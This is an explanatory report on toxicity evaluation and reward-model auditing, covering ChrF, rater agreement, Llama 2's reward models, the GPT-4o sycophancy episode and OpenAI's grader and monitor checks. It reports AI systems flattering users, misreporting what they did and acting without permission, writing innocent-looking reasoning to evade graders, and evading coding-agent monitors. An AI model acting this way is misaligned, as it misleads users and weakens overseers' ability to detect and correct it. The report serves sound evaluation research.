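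They suggested ChrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference rewrite, as a partial automatic substitute for people. But Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared automatic measures with native speakers' ratings of 20 systems in nine languages, and found almost no correlation between ChrF and human ratings of fluency in English, Arabic, German, Chinese and Ukrainian. Sentences that say the same thing in different words share few character sequences. Protasov and colleagues also propose a different way to score rewrites with a toxicity classifier. A rewrite scores 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input, and 1 if the classifier rates it at least as harmless as a person's rewrite. This ceiling would remove the reward for making harmless text look even more harmless, but an insult that the classifier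 misses would still score 1.

### When the ranking depends on a chosen weight

Developers often combine toxicity with a second quality, such as keeping the meaning, and have to decide how much each one counts. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared two instructions for rewriting an offensive sentence. Under the guided instruction, the language model received a list of the harmful words and changed only those. Under the unguided one, it could rewrite the whole sentence. The automatic score was

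Q = λ · (fall in Perspective score) + (1 − λ) · (similarity to the original)

with λ between 0 and 1. On 30 pairs of rewrites, the guided version won 87 per cent of the time when only similarity counted and 23 per cent when only toxicity counted. The two methods changed places somewhere between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4. A researcher could report either method as the better one by choosing λ, and nothing in the scores says which value is right.

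Thirty-one people compared 60 pairs of rewrites without knowing which method had produced which text. They preferred the unguided rewrite on 39 pairs and the guided one on 15, with no clear winner on six. For the 30 sentences that Park had classed as strong, they preferred the guided rewrite on 14 and the unguided one on 13. For the 30 mild sentences, they preferred the guided rewrite on one and the unguided one on 26. Park assigned these classes without independent validation, and half of the sentences were written or curated for the study, so this difference between strong and mild sentences may not hold for other text. Two LLM judges also preferred the unguided rewrites overall, but they agreed with people on individual pairs about as often as expected by chance.

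People who preferred the unguided rewrite most often said that the guided one had left harm in place. One input told somebody, with an expletive, that they were a waste of space. The guided rewrite removed only the expletive. Four people preferred it, while 25 preferred the unguided rewrite, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." A classifier that reacts to swearwords would give the guided rewrite a better score for an edit that most readers found insufficient. People who preferred the guided rewrite mostly complained that the other had changed too much, for example by turning an accusation of lying into an offer to clear up a misunderstanding. Toxicity fine-tuning can also leave harm in place or change too much, and a classifier score alone can't distinguish either failure from success.

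### How far raters agree

Human ratings are also noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Welbl and colleagues got 0.48 over all their toxicity ratings. The Russian crowdworkers reached 0.52 for toxicity, and experts doing the same task reached 0.58. Better training therefore removes only a little of the disagreement, most of which comes from the question raters are asked.

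Welbl and colleagues list kinds of text that their raters disagreed about, including neutral reports of war or crime, quotations of abuse, sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions, rudeness towards Nazis, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves. Some of these are harder to rate when a language model wrote them, because there is no author whose identity or intentions would settle whether the text is toxic.

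Written instructions can settle such cases, but then the result depends on the instructions. Logacheva and colleagues told their crowdworkers to accept covert aggression and sarcasm as non-toxic. Raters following that rule would accept "a pleasure to work with, as long as you explain everything twice" and find nothing wrong with a model that had learned to write it. The DeepMind team adapted the instructions that Jigsaw had used to label Perspective's training data. This made the comparison with Perspective fair, but it also meant that the raters used nearly the same definition of toxicity that the classifier was trained on. Earlier research had recommended telling raters that African-American English uses some offensive words harmlessly. The team did not do so, arguing that a language model should not use such words in any case. In the terms of the scorer model, a panel of readers also has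 a shared error, and two panels with the same instructions will have the same one.

Three to five raters per output, the usual number, can be too few. In the Russian study, combining three answers per sentence left about 10 per cent of the labels wrong, and combining ten or more reduced this to at most 3 per cent for toxicity. Even 3 per cent is a serious problem when toxic outputs are rare. In the example with 100,000 continuations, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains about two toxic ones. If readers mislabel 3 per cent of the harmless ones, they add about 30 false reports, and the estimated number of missed toxic outputs rises from 200 to about 3,200. Having a second, larger group reread every output that the first readers mark as toxic fixes this and adds little work, because there are only about 30 such outputs.

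A model trained on people's ratings can also mislead raters, because its training rewards whatever convinces them, including text that only seems harmless.

### What the reading costs

Reading abuse is unpleasant, which limits how an audit can be done. Welbl and colleagues asked their annotators at intervals whether the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic language. Based on each person's most negative answer, 30 per cent said "much more" and another 32 per cent "a bit more". Annotators could refuse the task, split their time with other work and decide how long to continue, and some did refuse. The researchers also limited outputs with a Perspective score above 0.5 to 30 per cent of what people read. Such a limit makes it hard to run an audit that reads only the worst outputs. The mixed sample in the worked example fits the limit more easily because outputs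 flagged by the training scorer make up 200 of the 1,200 readings, although the held-out scorer's picks add some abuse too.

The number of judgements varies widely with the design. Park's study took 1,860 judgements for 60 pairs, and the AURA study took 3,500 for 700 pairs. The Russian competition needed around 130,000 for toxicity alone, with at least ten people rating each sentence and 875 sentences from each of fifteen sources. The audit in the worked example would take 3,600 judgements with three readers per output. At 20 seconds each, that is 20 hours of reading, or 40 if the developer also audits the starting model, which is needed to know how much the training changed. Paying readers for this costs much more than running a classifier but much less than most training runs. Even so, a developer will be able to audit only a few checkpoints, not all of them.

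### Auditing a model trained on its tail

The raters in these studies judged models with filtered training data, filtered outputs or weakened neurons, and systems that rewrite sentences. None of them judged the outputs of a model fine-tuned with CVaR, so these studies provide no direct human evidence on whether training on the tail removes the worst outputs or only those the scorer detects.

A developer could use the grouped sample to test this by having an ordinary RLHF model and a tail-trained one each write 100,000 continuations for the same prompts, mixing the samples so that readers don't know which model wrote what, and comparing the two models within each group. If tail training removes only the abuse that the training scorer detects, the number of truly toxic outputs should fall among the flagged ones but stay the same among those selected with the held-out scorer. If it makes the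 model less abusive in general, both numbers should fall.

The samples would have to be larger than in the worked example. With 300 readings from the held-out scorer's picks for each model, a drop in missed outputs from 120 to 60 would be only about twice the standard error of the difference, so the audit could barely detect it. Four times as many readings would at least halve that error. The extra readings should come from the held-out scorer's picks, since reading more of the outputs the training scorer flagged would give no information about the ones it misses.

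## What developers report from training released models

Companies that release chatbots have the staff, labels and user traffic to run far larger audits than the academic studies did, and some publish accounts of their work. Their evidence comes from full-size models and real users. But a company usually trains one version for release, with no second run that omits the check to compare it with, and it chooses which results to publish.

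### Llama 2 and the more general reward model

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers describe how they trained an open family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Annotators wrote prompts, compared two responses from different versions of the model and chose the better one. In weekly batches they made about 1.4 million comparisons, which the researchers used to train two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A simple rule combined the two, where g is the response to prompt p:

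reward = safety score, if p is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

At the 0.15 threshold, 89 per cent of the responses that the safety scorer flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses. If the prompt had no risk tag, the helpfulness scorer alone determined the reward for the unsafe responses it missed.

The 89 per cent would not hold in ordinary use, because the test prompts were mostly attempts to provoke the model. Annotators labelled about 44 per cent of the responses in Meta's safety data unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the scorer flagged about 5 per cent of safe responses. At that rate, if 2 per cent of outputs were unsafe, as in the earlier example, about five in six of its flags would be false alarms.

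To save time, the team chose between candidate models using the scores from its latest reward models, and had people rate only the major versions. It knew this could favor models that exploited flaws in the scorers, so it also scored the models with a more general reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets, and checked whether the two sets of scores diverged. The team reports that it had not yet seen any divergence, and guesses that the repeated rounds of new labels may have helped prevent it.

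The general reward model was not fully independent of Meta's own scorers, which had also learned partly from public preference data. The safety scorer used all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Any errors in those labels could affect both sides of the check, as in the split-data test of Bai and colleagues. Meta reports no scores from the general model, so readers can't judge how large a divergence the researchers would have noticed.

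Comparisons with ChatGPT in the same report are more informative. From the third round of RLHF onwards, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT more than half the time on both safety and helpfulness. The researchers suspected that the reward models favoured Llama 2, so they used GPT-4 as a second judge. GPT-4 chose Llama 2 less often, but still more than 60 per cent of the time for the final version. People who compared answers to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts preferred Llama 2 in 36 per cent of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Llama 2's lead was therefore smaller with judges further removed from its training. The prompts differed between these tests, so the size of the drop means little. The reward models may also have favoured Llama 2's style from the start, rather than becoming more biased during training.

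The researchers' guess about the new labels is plausible. They collected each batch on the latest model's outputs because they had found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text it has not seen. But they did not train a version without the new labels, and other parts of the recipe could also explain the result. They used a KL penalty, and in the early rounds they fine-tuned the model on the best of several sampled answers instead of using PPO. When they added PPO, they ran it for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Large scorers and plentiful labels also delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

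Two of the team's practices apply to any repeated training. By the third round, the model had become worse at writing rhyming poems, which the team traced to fine-tuning only on samples from the round before. They corrected this by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds. In each labelling round, they also drew responses from both the new model and the previous one, so they could tell from the annotators' choices whether the new model was better, without extra labelling.

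### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

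OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training reward that combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

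Adding a scorer to a reward can make the reward worse, even when the new scorer is useful in most cases. In an invented example, a user asks whether to quit a steady job tomorrow to sell paintings. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever user feedback has a weight above 0.375.

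Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Among the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, some disliked the change in tone and some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as a problem.

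OpenAI had to weigh those impressions against good automatic scores and happy users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that relying on a tester's impression feels risky when it is hard to say exactly what is wrong. It might have helped to have people read a few hundred pairs of replies from the old and new versions, without knowing which was which, and mark the one that flattered the user more. The company could then have considered a measure of the testers' concern alongside its other results.

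The A/B test was also much less independent of training than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and how much people used the model. Thumbs ratings had just become part of the reward, so the test partly repeated the training signal. Users who enjoy agreement will rate a flattering model highly in both training and the test.

That lesson applies directly to toxicity, since a company that trains against one kind of user report and then tests with the same kind has no held-out scorer. Other parts of the episode apply less well. Most people dislike being insulted, so their ratings should be a better guide to abuse than to flattery, except when a user wants the model to mock someone else. Toxic replies are also much rarer than flattering ones. Flattery affected enough conversations for OpenAI to recognise it within days, but one insult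 in 10,000 replies would hardly change the average rating in an A/B test.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. The model had also done poorly on alignment tests, so OpenAI did not have to trust its testers over good scores, as it would have had to in the GPT-4o decision.

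OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways its pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model before restoring access. The new tests can show whether those particular failures have been fixed, but they are weaker evidence about other failures because the same incidents guided both the tests and the repairs.

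### How developers check their automatic graders

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after the GPT-4o episode, the company trained directly against sycophancy by scoring the model's replies for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64 per cent. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

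The agreement between the two results shows that the improvement was not limited to the test conversations. It could still be limited to the grader's scores, since the account of the sycophancy training does not specify whether the same grader supplied the reward and the test results. If it did, all the figures would leave out any form of flattery that the grader fails to detect, however many real conversations OpenAI sampled.

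OpenAI published a comparison between its grader for factual errors and human checkers. An LLM judge with web access marked claims in GPT-5's answers as right or wrong, and people who checked the claims independently agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. When researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to have correctly identified more errors than the people had. This check is useful, and few of the toxicity studies include one like it. However, the researchers inspected only the disagreements, so they may have missed errors that both the judge and the people made.

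The LLM judges that test for forbidden content gave GPT-5's main model significantly worse results than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexually exploitative outputs and concluded that they broke the rules but were of low severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar review. On a set of difficult conversations, the judge rated 86.8% of replies acceptable under the hate policy, compared with 94.3% for the previous model. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score. These were false alarms, because translating such text does not break its rules.

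In both reviews, people read the outputs because the score was bad. A review prompted this way can only make the model look safer. To find what the judge missed, they would also have to read a sample of the outputs it passed, as in the grouped audit described earlier.

OpenAI also estimates how often GPT-5.5 would break its rules in ordinary use. It takes anonymised conversations with the previous model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the new replies automatically. About 0.056 per cent of replies would count as potential harassment, before any other safeguards act. These replies are closer to what users see than replies to a set of difficult prompts, but a rate this low depends heavily on the grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent even if the model never harassed anyone, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm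 rate in its discussion of the estimate. OpenAI tested the method by having the previous model rewrite its own replies and comparing the results with the real ones. Because they differed, OpenAI calls the procedure experimental and warns of sometimes significant bias.

The card's most detailed error rates are for a monitor, an LLM that reads the work of coding agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. People had labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3, and the monitor rated each one ten times. It gave a 3 or higher in 97.6 per cent of those 210 ratings. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69 per cent.

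The researchers simulated a new kind of misbehaviour by deleting a category's description from the monitor's instructions and rerunning the monitor on examples of that category. It still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases at 2 or more, but fewer than half at 3 or more. People at OpenAI mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would miss most unfamiliar misbehaviour. The company is building further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings. A toxicity team could run the same experiment by deleting the description of backhanded compliments from an LLM judge's instructions and counting how many it still catches.

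OpenAI corrected for a known scoring flaw when it reported GPT-5.5's health results. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, tends to give longer answers more points. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of wordiness, estimated how much length alone raised the score, and subtracted about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Before the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. After it, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7, because GPT-5.1's answers were much longer. Toxicity scores have the opposite flaw, since short or empty replies score well. A developer could ask the untrained model for blander replies, measure how much its toxicity score improves, and treat a gain of that size in the fine-tuned model as doubtful.

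### Evidence kept out of training

Some chatbots write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave as before. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend that people as well as AI agents review the training data. These recommendations are not evidence of how consistently OpenAI has followed them.

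If the grader doesn't see a model's reasoning during training, that reasoning can serve as a kind of held-out evidence. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 suggest that it is worth protecting, because monitors that could read the reasoning detected much more than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. For toxicity, the reasoning might contain a plan to insult someone politely, even if every classifier passes the reply. The separation is imperfect, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers, and training on the answers can change the reasoning too. This check also doesn't work for models such as GPT-2, which continue a text without writing separate reasoning.

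Anthropic plans to check a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training against its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and to describe the process in its risk reports. The sample can include outputs that a scorer wrongly rewarded. But the review aims to find serious inconsistencies that Claude can detect, so it could miss errors that Claude shares with its scorers.

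In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. A developer is less likely to have trained its model against a rival's private tests than against its own. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, false claims and scheming, but did not include a separate test for toxic language.

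In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements letting four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models from inside the company. Their access can include training and evaluation data, source code and versions of a model saved during training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The first assessments concentrate on whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this, so they may not examine toxicity scorers.
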